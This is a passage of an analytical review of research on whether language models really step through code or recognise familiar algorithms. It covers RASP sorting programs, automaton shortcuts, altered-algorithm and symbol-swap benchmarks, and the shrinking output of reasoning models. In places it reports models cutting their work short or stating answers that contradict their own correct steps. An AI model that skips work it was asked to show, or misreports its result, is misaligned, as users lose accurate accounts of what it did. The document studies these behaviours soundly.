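|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2, 4, 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 2 |
| 1 | none | 0 |

The four counts don't depend on each other, so a machine with access to the whole list can do them all at once. Transformers are well suited to this because their attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, compare each position with many others in parallel.

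*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) uses a small programming language called RASP to describe what a transformer can compute. Its `select` operation compares every item in one sequence with every item in another and marks the pairs that meet a condition. `selector_width` counts the marks for each position. `aggregate` fetches the values at the marked positions and averages them if there are several. According to *Tracr* (2023), a `select` followed by an `aggregate` roughly corresponds to one attention head, and operations on single items correspond to the layers between the heads.

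With these operations, a sorting program takes a few lines:

```
smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <) or
          (select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <));
place   = selector_width(smaller);
chosen  = select(place, indices, ==);
sorted  = aggregate(chosen, tokens);
```

Here `tokens` is the list and `indices` holds the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. For [5, 2, 4, 1], `place` is [3, 1, 2, 0]. The `chosen` line then finds the number that belongs at each position in the answer. Position 0 gets the 1, position 1 gets the 2, and the result is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The second line of the program handles repeats by treating the earlier of two equal numbers as smaller. Without that line, both 4s in [4, 2, 4] would go to place 1, and nothing would fill place 2.

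The program has no loops. RASP doesn't allow loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The same lines of code sort four numbers or 40. More numbers still take more work, and 40 numbers make 1,600 pairs, about twice the 780 comparisons in bubble sort, but the network compares all the pairs at the same time.

Weiss and colleagues calculated that their sorting program fits into two layers with one attention head each, and trained transformers of that size to sort. The best of four reached 99.96% accuracy. Networks with one layer did nearly as well, averaging 99.0%. Their attention was spread fairly evenly over the list, which suggested a bucket sort. A bucket sort counts how often each possible value appears, then writes the values in order, each the right number of times. This works when there are few possible values, and the numbers in La Malfa and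 colleagues' lists could take only 101 values.

GPT-3.5-Turbo writes its answer one token at a time, and each position can use only earlier text, so it couldn't use the RASP program exactly as written. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) defines a version of RASP with this restriction, in which an aggregate can return the largest of the selected values. Applying the same operation to the negatives of the numbers finds the smallest, which is enough for sorting. After writing 1 and 2, the model looks back for numbers greater than 2, finds 5 and 4, and writes 4. It does one such lookup for each number in the answer and needs to write only the answer.

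Looking only for the smallest number greater than 58 would skip any repeated 58s, so the model also has to compare how many 58s it has written with how many the list contains. An error in that comparison could also explain the missing 58 in the answer that La Malfa and colleagues printed.

### Shortcuts for other step-by-step processes

Other processes that seem to need many steps also have shortcuts. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied processes with a limited number of states, in which each input moves the process from one state to the next:

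q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Here q_t is the state after step t, σ_t is the input at that step, and δ is the rule for updating the state. Applying the rule to T inputs, one input at a time, takes T steps. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a series of networks, one for each length T, that compute every state correctly and whose number of layers grows more slowly than T.

The simplest example is a switch that some inputs flip and others leave alone. Its final position depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, and one attention layer can count the flips in parallel. The same reasoning gives the result of 125 sign changes in the nested-loop program described earlier.

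There is also a general method, which is to treat each input as a table that lists, for every state the process might be in, the state it would move to. Two neighbouring tables combine into one that covers both steps. With eight steps, the first round of combining leaves four tables, the second two and the third one, so three rounds replace eight steps. A thousand steps need only ten rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can do this for any process of this kind, with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps.

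A fixed number of layers is enough for many processes, however long the input. But when the input is long, a network of fixed depth and reasonable size can't keep track of five objects that repeatedly change places unless two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same, which theorists doubt.

The general method doesn't help much with sorting, because the tables need an entry for every possible state. Forty different numbers can be arranged in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders, far more than any network could store. If a model sorts 40 numbers directly, it must use a method specific to sorting, such as counting.

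Liu and colleagues also tested whether networks learn shortcuts during training. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 processes, using inputs 100 steps long. On every process, the best networks got more than 99% right on new inputs of the same kind, although training was unstable and many runs did worse. The networks can't have memorised the answers, because they saw at most a million inputs, a tiny fraction of those possible.

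These shortcuts were brittle, however. Networks trained on a switch that flipped about half the time became less accurate when flips were much rarer or more common. They had apparently learned to count the flips and check whether the total was odd, and they failed on counts they had rarely seen. Accuracy also fell sharply on inputs longer than those in training. Networks trained to write out each state in turn stayed accurate in both cases.

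This research shows what a transformer can do and makes direct sorting plausible, but it doesn't show what GPT-3.5-Turbo did. The networks were small and each learned a single task, whereas La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo through an online service and saw only its text. Even a small network's method is hard to guess from its accuracy. The two-layer sorters did as well as the RASP program predicted, but their attention patterns matched the program's only after Weiss and colleagues trained them to. Evidence on large models therefore has to come from their answers, especially on code where recognising the task wouldn't help or would mislead them.

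### Arithmetic with nothing to recognise

La Malfa and colleagues generated straight-line programs of 10 to 50 lines that add, subtract and copy five variables, and asked for the final value of one of them. A shorter example in the paper starts with `a0` at −1, `a1` at 0 and `a2` at −6. It adds `a2` to `a1`, copies `a2` into `a0`, subtracts `a0` from itself, copies `a0` into `a1` and subtracts `a2` from `a0`. The variables end at 6, 0 and −6. Unlike sorting code, these lines don't compute any well-known function, so a model can't get the answer by identifying one.

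Most errors on these programs came in replies that gave only the final result (more than 95% of cases for GPT-4). The pattern was similar in a related test where only some of the lines affected the answer. This fits the recognition account, which predicts that skipping the steps does a lot of harm only when the model has no other way to reach the answer.

But the 95% figure is hard to interpret because the paper's text doesn't give the number of GPT-4's correct replies that also left out the steps. Suppose GPT-4 gave 100 replies and 20 were wrong, 19 of which had only a result. If 25 replies in total had only a result, 76% of those were wrong, compared with about 1% of the replies with steps. If 95 had only a result, the error rate was 20% with or without steps. Harder programs might also have caused both the errors and the short replies.

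In the related test, the programs had 20 or 30 lines, of which between 5 and 20 were needed for the answer. These lines formed the critical path. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5-Turbo overall, but its accuracy fell more steeply as the critical path approached the length of the whole program. This could mean that GPT-4 picked out the relevant lines and ignored the rest, but a model that worked through every line would also do worse with a longer critical path, because more of its mistakes would affect the answer.

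### Small changes to familiar algorithms

A more direct test changes what a familiar algorithm computes. La Malfa and colleagues did this with five algorithms. They used the version of each that appears most often on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and removed function names that would identify the algorithms. The outputs below are calculated from the printed code, except for the last row, which follows the paper's description.

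| Familiar algorithm | Altered version | Input | Familiar output | Altered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | Padovan numbers | 10 | 55 | 12 |
| Ascending bubble sort | Descending bubble sort | [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] | [3, 2, 1] |
| Sum of the numbers below n | Even numbers added, odd ones subtracted | 10 | 45 | −5 |
| Is n prime? | Is n + 1 prime? | 10 | no | yes |
| Sum of a Collatz sequence | Sum of its even numbers only | 6 | 55 | 46 |

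Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two, and each Padovan number is the sum of the numbers two and three places before it. In a Collatz sequence, each even number is followed by half its value and each odd number by three times its value plus one, until the sequence reaches 1.

GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B were accurate on the familiar algorithms, but their accuracy "dropped significantly" on the altered ones. The group shows the accuracies in a chart but doesn't state the size of the drops in the text. With 50 simulations of each program, the margin of error is up to about 14 percentage points, so smaller differences could be due to chance. The Chain of Simulation prompt helped slightly in most cases.

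Some pairs are better tests than others. For the whole numbers from 1 to 100, "Is n prime?" and "Is n + 1 prime?" have the same answer 51 times, so a model that overlooked the change would still get about half the answers right. The two sums almost never match each other, nor do the two sorts, so a model that overlooked those changes would score close to zero.

The printed program for the sum stops at n − 1, so it returns 45 for n = 10. The well-known formula for adding up the first n whole numbers, n(n + 1)/2, gives 55. The models did well on this program, so they can't simply have recognised a famous sum and used the textbook formula. They may have recognised the sum and noticed where the loop stops, or they may have seen this exact version often enough to know what it returns.

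The wrong answers are more informative than the scores. La Malfa and colleagues describe "errors of large order of magnitude", as you would expect if a model gave the familiar algorithm's output. Their code gives 200 for the 20th Padovan number, while the 20th Fibonacci number is 6,765. A single addition error would usually give an answer much closer to 200. The description is general, though, and the paper doesn't count how many wrong answers exactly matched the familiar algorithm's output.

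The group also gave partly written versions of both functions to GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a related model that continues text. For the Padovan function, the model's third most likely next token would have turned the code into the Fibonacci function. This shows that the familiar function influences the model's predictions about the unfamiliar one. But the test involved writing code, so it's only indirect evidence about how models simulate it.

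### A descending sort that doesn't sort

La Malfa and colleagues also tried a more complicated version of descending bubble sort, on which GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 both scored zero. It replaces the usual swap with two lines, shown here with a shorter name for the list:

```
v[j]   = max(v[j], v[j+1])
v[j+1] = min(v[j], v[j+1])
```

The code seems meant to put the larger number on the left and the smaller one on the right. But the first line overwrites `v[j]` before the second line uses it. If the two numbers are 1 and 2, the first line makes both of them 2, and the second takes the smaller of 2 and 2, so the 1 is lost. The second line never changes anything, because after the first line `v[j]` is always at least as large as `v[j+1]`.

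On [3, 1, 2], the run goes as follows:

| Pass | Numbers compared | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 1 | [3, 1, 2] |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | [3, 2, 2] |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | [3, 2, 2] |

The program returns [3, 2, 2], whereas a descending sort would return [3, 2, 1]. It replaces each number with the largest number from that point to the end of the list, so [5, 2, 4, 1] becomes [5, 4, 4, 1]. The result matches a descending sort only if the list was already in descending order. For ten different numbers in random order, the chance of that is about one in 3.6 million.

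If the models received this code and the group graded their answers against an interpreter's output, any model that recognised a sort and returned a sorted list would have failed. The zero scores fit this explanation, but they also fit a model that attempted the steps and made mistakes. The paper reports the scores without the answers, so we can't tell which happened. An answer of [3, 2, 1] would suggest recognition, while one such as [3, 3, 2] would suggest a failed simulation.

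The paper calls the program a descending bubble sort and attributes the failure to its more convoluted swap, so the group may not have noticed that it doesn't sort. If the group graded the answers against a correctly sorted list, a model that executed the code perfectly would have scored zero. If the printed version contains a copying mistake and the original assigned both values at once, the program did sort, and the models failed at an ordinary sort written in an unusual way. The example is strong evidence for recognition only if neither happened.

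### Changing what the symbols mean

Later researchers kept the structure of programs but changed what the symbols mean. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* introduces PLSemanticsBench, a benchmark of programs in a small language resembling C. The prompt includes formal rules for how each instruction works. In one condition, the rules swap the meanings of common operators, so that, for example, + means subtraction and < means "greater than". If n is 2, the instruction `n = (n + 1)` then sets n to 1. In another condition, the operators and keywords are replaced with symbols from Caucasian Albanian, a rarely used ancient script, and are defined only by the rules.

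The researchers tested 11 models. For some of them, the table shows the percentage of short, human-written programs where the model correctly predicted the final values of all the variables. The first two models aren't reasoning models, so the prompt asked them to think step by step. Most columns use "small-step" rules, which each describe one tiny operation. The fourth column uses a coarser notation called K.

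| Model | Usual symbols | Swapped | Swapped, K notation | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65 | 3 | 2 | 27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77 | 2 | 3 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 21 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 71 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 41 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 97 | 100 |

Swapping familiar symbols lowered scores more than introducing unknown ones. Most of the models could learn a new sign for addition from the rules, but had much more trouble treating + as subtraction. Writing out the reasoning didn't fix this, since a model can still give the symbols their ordinary meaning in the steps it writes. With written reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B's score rose from 25% to 77% with the usual symbols but fell from 5% to 2% with swapped ones.

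Gemini 2.5 Pro was hardly affected on these programs, so the problem isn't inherent to language models. But on much longer, randomly generated programs, with a median length of 794 lines, swapping symbols cut its accuracy from 69% to 39% with small-step rules, and new symbols cut it to 47%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Predicting final values was also much easier than producing a full trace. When asked for every rule and every intermediate state, only four of the models got any traces completely right. With small-step rules and the usual symbols, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 32% of traces completely right and GPT-5-mini got 17%. The scoring is strict, since one wrong rule number makes the whole trace wrong. But the results mean models often gave correct final values for programs they couldn't fully trace in this format.

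In October 2026, some of the same researchers published a simpler test called PrEx. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, asked models whether a program would run successfully and, if not, which rule it broke. They took 491 valid programs and made five faulty versions of each: one with a division by zero, one with a remainder after division by zero, one with an undeclared variable, and two with a `break` or `continue` instruction outside a loop. The models were open ones with up to 32 billion parameters. These are some of the accuracies on human-written programs with small-step rules, in percent:

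| Model | Usual symbols | Swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 98 | 71 | 88 |
| Ministral 3 14B, with reasoning | 99 | 78 | 89 |
| Ministral 3 14B, answer only | 87 | 78 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with reasoning | 97 | 78 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, answer only | 92 | 71 | 45 |

Here the new symbols usually caused larger drops than the swapped ones. Across all models and both notations, the median drop on human-written programs was 32 points with new symbols and 19 with swapped ones, the reverse of the pattern in PLSemanticsBench.

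The design of PrEx probably explains most of this. The swap exchanges multiplication and division but doesn't affect the remainder sign, variable declarations, `break` or `continue`. Of the six kinds of program, only those with a division by zero depend directly on a swapped symbol, and they make up 16.7% of the total. The three strongest models lost between 18 and 27 points, not much more than they would have lost by misreading only those programs. Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on division by zero fell after the swap. The new symbols also replaced `break` and `continue`, and the models became especially bad at spotting errors involving those two. In PLSemanticsBench, a model can hardly predict a final value without using the swapped operators, so the swap affects far more of the test.

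Marinov and colleagues also write in their introduction that models given a slightly modified sorting algorithm often give the standard sorted output. This claim is very close to the recognition account, but they cite earlier research for it, and PrEx doesn't test it.

### Is altered code just harder?

Models might do worse on altered programs simply because those programs are harder or less common. Some of the changes add work. The printed Padovan program, for example, tracks one more number than the Fibonacci program and makes four assignments in each round of the loop instead of three, although La Malfa and colleagues write that their variations don't affect the length or complexity of the code. The extra work could cause a few more mistakes, but probably not a large drop in accuracy.

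A more serious alternative is that a model might work through a program step by step, but do it more reliably when it has seen similar code before. The same paper contains a possible example. All the models were poor at simulating logical "and" and "or" instructions, even though a very simple neural network can compute them. The group suggests that such instructions are rare in training data, an explanation that doesn't involve recognising a familiar algorithm. Rarity could also explain the lower scores on Padovan numbers.

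PLSemanticsBench offers the best evidence that rarity isn't the whole explanation. Almost no training data can contain programs written in Caucasian Albanian symbols, yet most models handled these better than programs that gave familiar symbols swapped meanings, even though the new symbols split into more tokens and made the programs longer. PLSemanticsBench also tested whether the models could read the rules by having them match each rule to a description in plain English. Most scored close to 100%, including on the swapped rules. So difficulty reading the notation can't account for most of the drop, although QwQ 32B's jump from 7% to 71% in K notation shows that the form of the rules can matter a great deal.

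Low scores with swapped symbols show that old associations interfere with the rules in the prompt, but they don't show that a whole routine calls up a familiar result, as the recognition account of lazy execution claims. The interference might come from single symbols. A model could work through a program one instruction at a time and occasionally add when + now means subtraction. If it made this kind of mistake in 10% of operations, it would get through 20 operations without one only 12% of the time.

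The descending bubble sort comes closest to testing that claim, since a model that recognises only "a sort" is likely to return the numbers in ascending order. La Malfa and colleagues don't report results for this sort by list length or say how many wrong answers were ascending lists. To connect the descending sort to the lazy execution regime, someone would have to give it to GPT-3.5-Turbo with 10 and with 40 numbers, and record the order of the numbers in each reply and the reply's length in tokens. Short replies that list the 40 numbers in ascending order would be strong evidence that the model had recognised a sort and stopped following the code.

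## Why would a longer input lead to a shorter trace?

Recognising the code as a sorting routine would not by itself explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo's replies got shorter as the lists got longer, because the model could then have skipped the steps on 10 numbers as easily as on 40. A longer list takes up more of the prompt, and its full trace may not fit in the space available. The trace is also longer than most users want to read, and it gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Any of these could lead a model to leave out steps, but the explanations predict different patterns, and the published results don't show which one is right.

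### The list's share of the prompt

In their own brief explanation, La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the model's bias towards sorting shows more clearly "when the input is a consistent portion of the prompt", where "consistent" evidently means "considerable".

For any one routine, the code and instructions stay the same while the list grows. At about three tokens per number, counting the comma and space, 10 numbers take about 30 tokens and 40 take about 120. The group's recursive bubble sort is five lines long, so by a rough count the list grows from a fifth of the prompt to about half. The recursive merge sort has nearly 40 lines, so the list grows from less than a tenth of the prompt to about a quarter.

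If the list's share of the prompt is what matters, GPT-3.5-Turbo should treat merge sort on 40 numbers much like bubble sort on 15, and the number of tokens in the trace should fall most for the shortest programs. The group should be able to check the second prediction in its logs. Adding long, irrelevant comments to the code should also make the model write out the steps again, because the list would be a smaller part of the prompt.

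The paper doesn't explain why the list's share should matter more than, say, the number of items in it. GPT-4 also kept tracing on long lists, so the effect would have to depend on the model as well as the prompt.

### Room for the trace

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service models*, the window was 4,096 tokens for the standard 0613 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and 16,384 for a larger variant. La Malfa and colleagues used the model through Microsoft's service but don't specify which variant.

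The maximum reply length was about the same for both versions. In the standard version, the prompt and the reply had to share the window, according to OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide. The larger variant accepted a longer prompt, but its output was limited to 4,096 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613* page. The group also set its own maximum, which it recorded in its code repository but not in the paper.

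At three tokens per number, the traces described earlier would need roughly this much space:

| Numbers in the list | Bubble sort, list after each pass | Merge sort, list after each round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 tokens | 120 tokens |
| 20 | 1,200 | 300 |
| 30 | 2,700 | 450 |
| 40 | 4,800 | 720 |

Reaching the limit doesn't explain the short replies at length 40, even though a bubble sort trace outgrows it somewhere between 30 and 40 numbers. The software cuts a reply off at the limit, so a trace that ran out of room would be among the longest replies and would usually lack a final answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo's replies at length 40 were short and mostly correct. The longer prompt also left almost as much room for the reply, since 30 extra numbers use about 90 tokens, or 2% of the smaller window.

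A lack of space could still explain the fall if the model had learned to avoid traces that wouldn't fit. For example, if the texts it was trained on had a maximum length, few of them could have contained a long list, its sorted version and every step in between. In that case, bubble sort traces should disappear as the list grows from 30 to 40 numbers, but merge sort traces should remain, because they need less than a fifth of the available space even for 40 numbers.

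Elsewhere in the paper, Llama-3-70B did worse on straight-line programs, especially long ones, when the group added worked examples to the prompts. The group attributes this to the model running out of context sooner.

It is unclear whether the group tested GPT-4 or GPT-4-Turbo, and the two models had different token limits. According to Microsoft, version 0613 of GPT-4 had a window of at least 8,192 tokens, enough for the whole bubble sort trace, so extra space could be why it kept tracing. GPT-4-Turbo could write at most 4,096 tokens, no more than GPT-3.5-Turbo, so extra space would not explain the result if the group used that model.

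### Training for short replies

Developers train chat models to give replies that people rate highly, and few people want to read 40 versions of the same list. This training could discourage long traces even when there is plenty of room for them.

A general preference for brevity would shorten the traces of short lists too, or cap the length of replies, but it wouldn't make replies shorter as the list grows. For that to happen, the model has to switch from tracing when the trace is fairly short to giving a bare answer when it would be very long. The switch should then depend on the expected length of the trace, not on the size of the window. Telling the model that a long reply is welcome should make the switch happen at a longer list, so running the Chain of Simulation prompt on GPT-3.5-Turbo with 40 numbers would be a simple test.

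Some evidence suggests that a model's tendency to stop short can change from one version to the next. In its notes on the 0125 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, Microsoft says the model completes tasks such as code generation more fully than the previous preview, and warns customers that they may get longer output as a result. The notes don't explain what OpenAI changed, and they don't cover GPT-3.5-Turbo.

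### Mistakes that add up

In the earlier illustration, a model that made one mistake in every 1,000 comparisons traced bubble sort correctly 96% of the time for 10 numbers and 46% of the time for 40. Suppose this model can also sort directly, for instance by counting, and gets 90% of lists right that way, whatever their length. Tracing is then more accurate only up to 105 comparisons, which bubble sort reaches at 15 numbers and merge sort at about 27.

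This shows that skipping the steps can be an advantage, but not that the model estimates its chances of success first. If training rewarded correct final answers, bare answers to long problems would have earned more reward than traces full of mistakes, and the model could have learned to skip the steps without making any such estimate. This is a guess, because the paper has no evidence about GPT-3.5-Turbo's training.

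The explanation fits the difference between the two OpenAI models. If a model made only one mistake in 10,000 comparisons, tracing would be the better method for up to about 45 numbers, so a model that reliable would gain nothing by switching within the lengths tested. But GPT-4 was probably also better at sorting directly, which would make switching worthwhile at shorter lengths.

### Reasoning models on larger puzzles

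Later researchers found a similar fall in output in reasoning models. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) tested four of these models on Tents, a logic puzzle played on a grid. The player must place a tent beside each tree so that no two tents touch and every row and column contains a given number of tents. A known method solves the puzzle in a number of steps proportional to the number of squares.

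On the puzzles they solved, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 also generated tokens roughly in proportion to the number of squares. None of the models solved a grid with more than 100 squares. The output of o3-mini peaked at about that size and fell on larger grids, but the researchers didn't see this fall in R1, QwQ-32B-Preview or Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. (For Gemini they measured response time, because they couldn't see how many tokens it used.) The study was small and cost about $80 in model fees.

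Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), mostly at Apple, found the same pattern more widely in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested o3-mini at two effort settings, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller 32-billion-parameter version of R1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning mode on. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step, and ran each model 25 times at each size.

The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move. They began to fail at seven or eight disks, and accuracy soon fell to almost zero.

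As the puzzles got larger, the models at first wrote more reasoning, but they began to write less near the size at which accuracy collapsed. The drop was clearest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models were mostly well below their token limits (64,000 for Claude and the DeepSeek models) when their reasoning got shorter.

The team also gave models the algorithm for two of the puzzles, expecting this to help because the models would only have to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models had trouble executing the method and not just finding it. The result for the other puzzle, Checker Jumping, is harder to interpret because its algorithm tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have to search for the solution.

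### Did the models run out of room?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argues that the collapse had more to do with the length of the required answers than with reasoning. At 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. Lawsen accepts that most of the models failed well before that limit, and suggests that they stopped writing early. The evidence is a model's reply that another user posted on Twitter, which ends, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

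Many replies ending like this would support the idea that training discourages long answers, but Lawsen quotes only one, and a model's stated reason for stopping may not be the real cause. Early stopping also can't explain all of the failures, because it would leave a list of moves incomplete without making any of them wrong. Shojaee and colleagues checked each move with a simulator and found that the first wrong move in an eight-disk solution typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves.

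Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. The models evidently knew the algorithm, which would explain why giving it to them didn't help. But writing the program doesn't show that they could carry out the steps themselves.

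Lawsen was also right about another of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat. The original study included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible to solve. The revised paper omits these versions and notes that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also blame the output limit, along with accumulating mistakes. They calculate that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44% of the time. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and at that accuracy a model would complete the 255 moves for eight disks about 97% of the time.

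A lower but constant accuracy per move doesn't explain the collapse well either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. If that means it solved 24 puzzles out of 25, the same error rate would let it solve about 71% of puzzles with eight disks, but its accuracy there was near zero. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should also come at about the same point however many disks there are. Claude sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12, so its error rate apparently rose with the size of the puzzle.

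Khan and colleagues describe the real problem as an "agentic gap", meaning that the models could solve the puzzles if they had tools. When allowed to run Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved River Crossing with up to five pairs. With 20 pairs and a boat for four, o4-mini found a valid solution after testing and discarding a faulty plan, while GPT-4o gave an invalid one. These results don't explain why written reasoning gets shorter, because a model that runs Python no longer has to work through the steps in text.

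GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote less when sorting long lists and stayed accurate, but the reasoning models wrote less on large puzzles and failed. This could be because a sorted list of 40 numbers is short, and a model can produce it without following the routine. The answer to an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi is the full list of at least 255 moves, so a model that leaves out steps is bound to be wrong. The same tendency to avoid long outputs could therefore lead to correct answers in one case and failures in the other, but nobody has shown that the two have a common cause.

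### Longer prompts for the same problem

In all of these experiments, a larger input also made the problem harder. Other researchers have kept the problem the same and added unrelated text to the prompt. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) did this in *Same Task, More Tokens*, using true-or-false questions that could be answered by combining two facts. They tested five models, including a slightly later version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, on prompts of about 250 to 3,000 tokens.

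When Levy and colleagues added up to 2,750 tokens to the prompt, average accuracy fell from 92% to 68%. As prompts that asked for reasoning first got longer, most of the models became more likely to give the answer before the reasoning. So a long prompt can make a model less likely to follow an instruction to show its steps. But the longest lists in the sorting test added only about 90 tokens.

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, carried out a similar test on newer reasoning models and counted the tokens they wrote. In one condition, they put a long passage of Shakespeare before each problem. These are the results for 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad:

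| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | With Shakespeare | Accuracy, problem alone | With Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 74.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | 82.8% | 80.3% |

The models wrote less even though the problems were identical. The problem also made up a smaller share of the prompt, so a growing share can't explain the shorter traces. In a follow-up test, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model continue from there. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no added text, 26% with 128 added tokens and 46% with about 16,000. The existing reasoning was the same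 each time, so the added text must have made the model more likely to stop.

This is still different from lazy execution, where GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to have left out the working itself. Here, most of the lost text came after the models had found a possible answer, when they would otherwise have checked it. For Qwen3-32B, the reasoning up to the first possible answer shrank by 12%, and the reasoning after it shrank by 36%.

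The effect was also weaker and less consistent when models answered without a separate reasoning stage, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 19% less on a set of easier mathematics problems with its reasoning mode off, and 53% less with it on. A small open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, wrote about 26% more when the prompt contained unrelated text, while three versions of Olmo trained for reasoning all wrote less.

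The differences between the Olmo versions suggest that training affects how a model responds to a long prompt. Rodionov and colleagues tested this by further training one of the reasoning versions on examples that included unrelated text. Before this training, adding Shakespeare to the prompt shortened the model's reasoning from 2,671 tokens to 1,908. Afterwards, the reasoning shortened only from 2,869 to 2,806, although the added text still made the model less accurate. Prompting for more effort worked less well. It made gpt-oss-120b write more overall, but adding Shakespeare still cut the model's reasoning by about half.

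### Experiments that would separate the explanations

For sorting, the most useful experiment would be to pad the prompt without changing the list. Bubble sort on 30 numbers needs about 2,700 tokens, which fits in GPT-3.5-Turbo's standard window. Adding 2,000 tokens of unrelated text would leave too little room. If space is the problem, the standard version should stop tracing, but the larger variant should not, because it would still have room. If the list's share of the prompt is the problem, padding should make skipping less likely.

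Two other changes would help separate the remaining explanations. One is to stop bubble sort after three passes, so a list of 40 numbers needs only 114 comparisons and about 360 tokens. The other is to run the full sort but ask for the list only after every tenth pass, which reduces the text to about 480 tokens but leaves the number of comparisons unchanged.

| Change to the task | List's share of the prompt | Lack of space | Training for short replies | Mistakes that add up |
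|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 numbers, 2,000 tokens of padding | more steps or no change | fewer steps | no change | no change |
| 40 numbers, three passes only | sorted list without steps | full trace | full trace | full trace |
| 40 numbers, list after every tenth pass | sorted list without steps | all four lists | all four lists | sorted list without steps |

After three passes the list usually isn't in order yet, so a model that returned a sorted list would also get the wrong answer. The wrong answer would make skipped steps easy to spot even without counting tokens.

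The padding test needs a control, because unrelated text can change a model's replies by itself. Researchers could add the same 2,000 tokens to a prompt with 10 numbers, where the trace takes only 300 tokens and fits easily. If those replies got shorter too, the padding would be affecting the model for some reason other than a lack of space.

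## How well do later models trace code, and what makes them do it?

Reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 usually predict the output of a short program correctly, but writing out every step of a long run is still hard for at least some of them. Researchers have tried to improve tracing with firmer prompts and training on real traces, or have avoided the problem by running the code. Most of their studies score only the final answer, so they can't show how often a model skips steps and still gets the right answer, as GPT-3.5-Turbo did on long lists.

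### Where reasoning models go wrong

In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) examined models' reasoning steps as well as their answers. They took 427 Python programs from two standard collections of programming problems, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, and chose 12 inputs for each program. Five inputs were ordinary, five were edge cases such as an empty string or the largest allowed value, and two were invalid. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and an OpenAI model that they refer to as both o4-mini and GPT-4o. They prompted the models to work through each program's branches, loops and changes to variables before predicting the output.

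Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the collection and the type of input. The four models together got 5.9% of the ordinary cases wrong and 10.8% of the edge cases. Three of the researchers then read the reasoning behind the wrong answers and labelled where it first departed from the real run, and why. They sorted the reasons into nine classes. These totals come from adding up the paper's counts for each model on valid inputs:

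| Class | What went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | arithmetic, number conversion or counting | 670 | 48% |
| Indexing | wrong position or range in a list or string | 127 | 9% |
| Misreported output | correct steps, then a different answer | 116 | 8% |
| Skipped statements | necessary steps left out | 113 | 8% |
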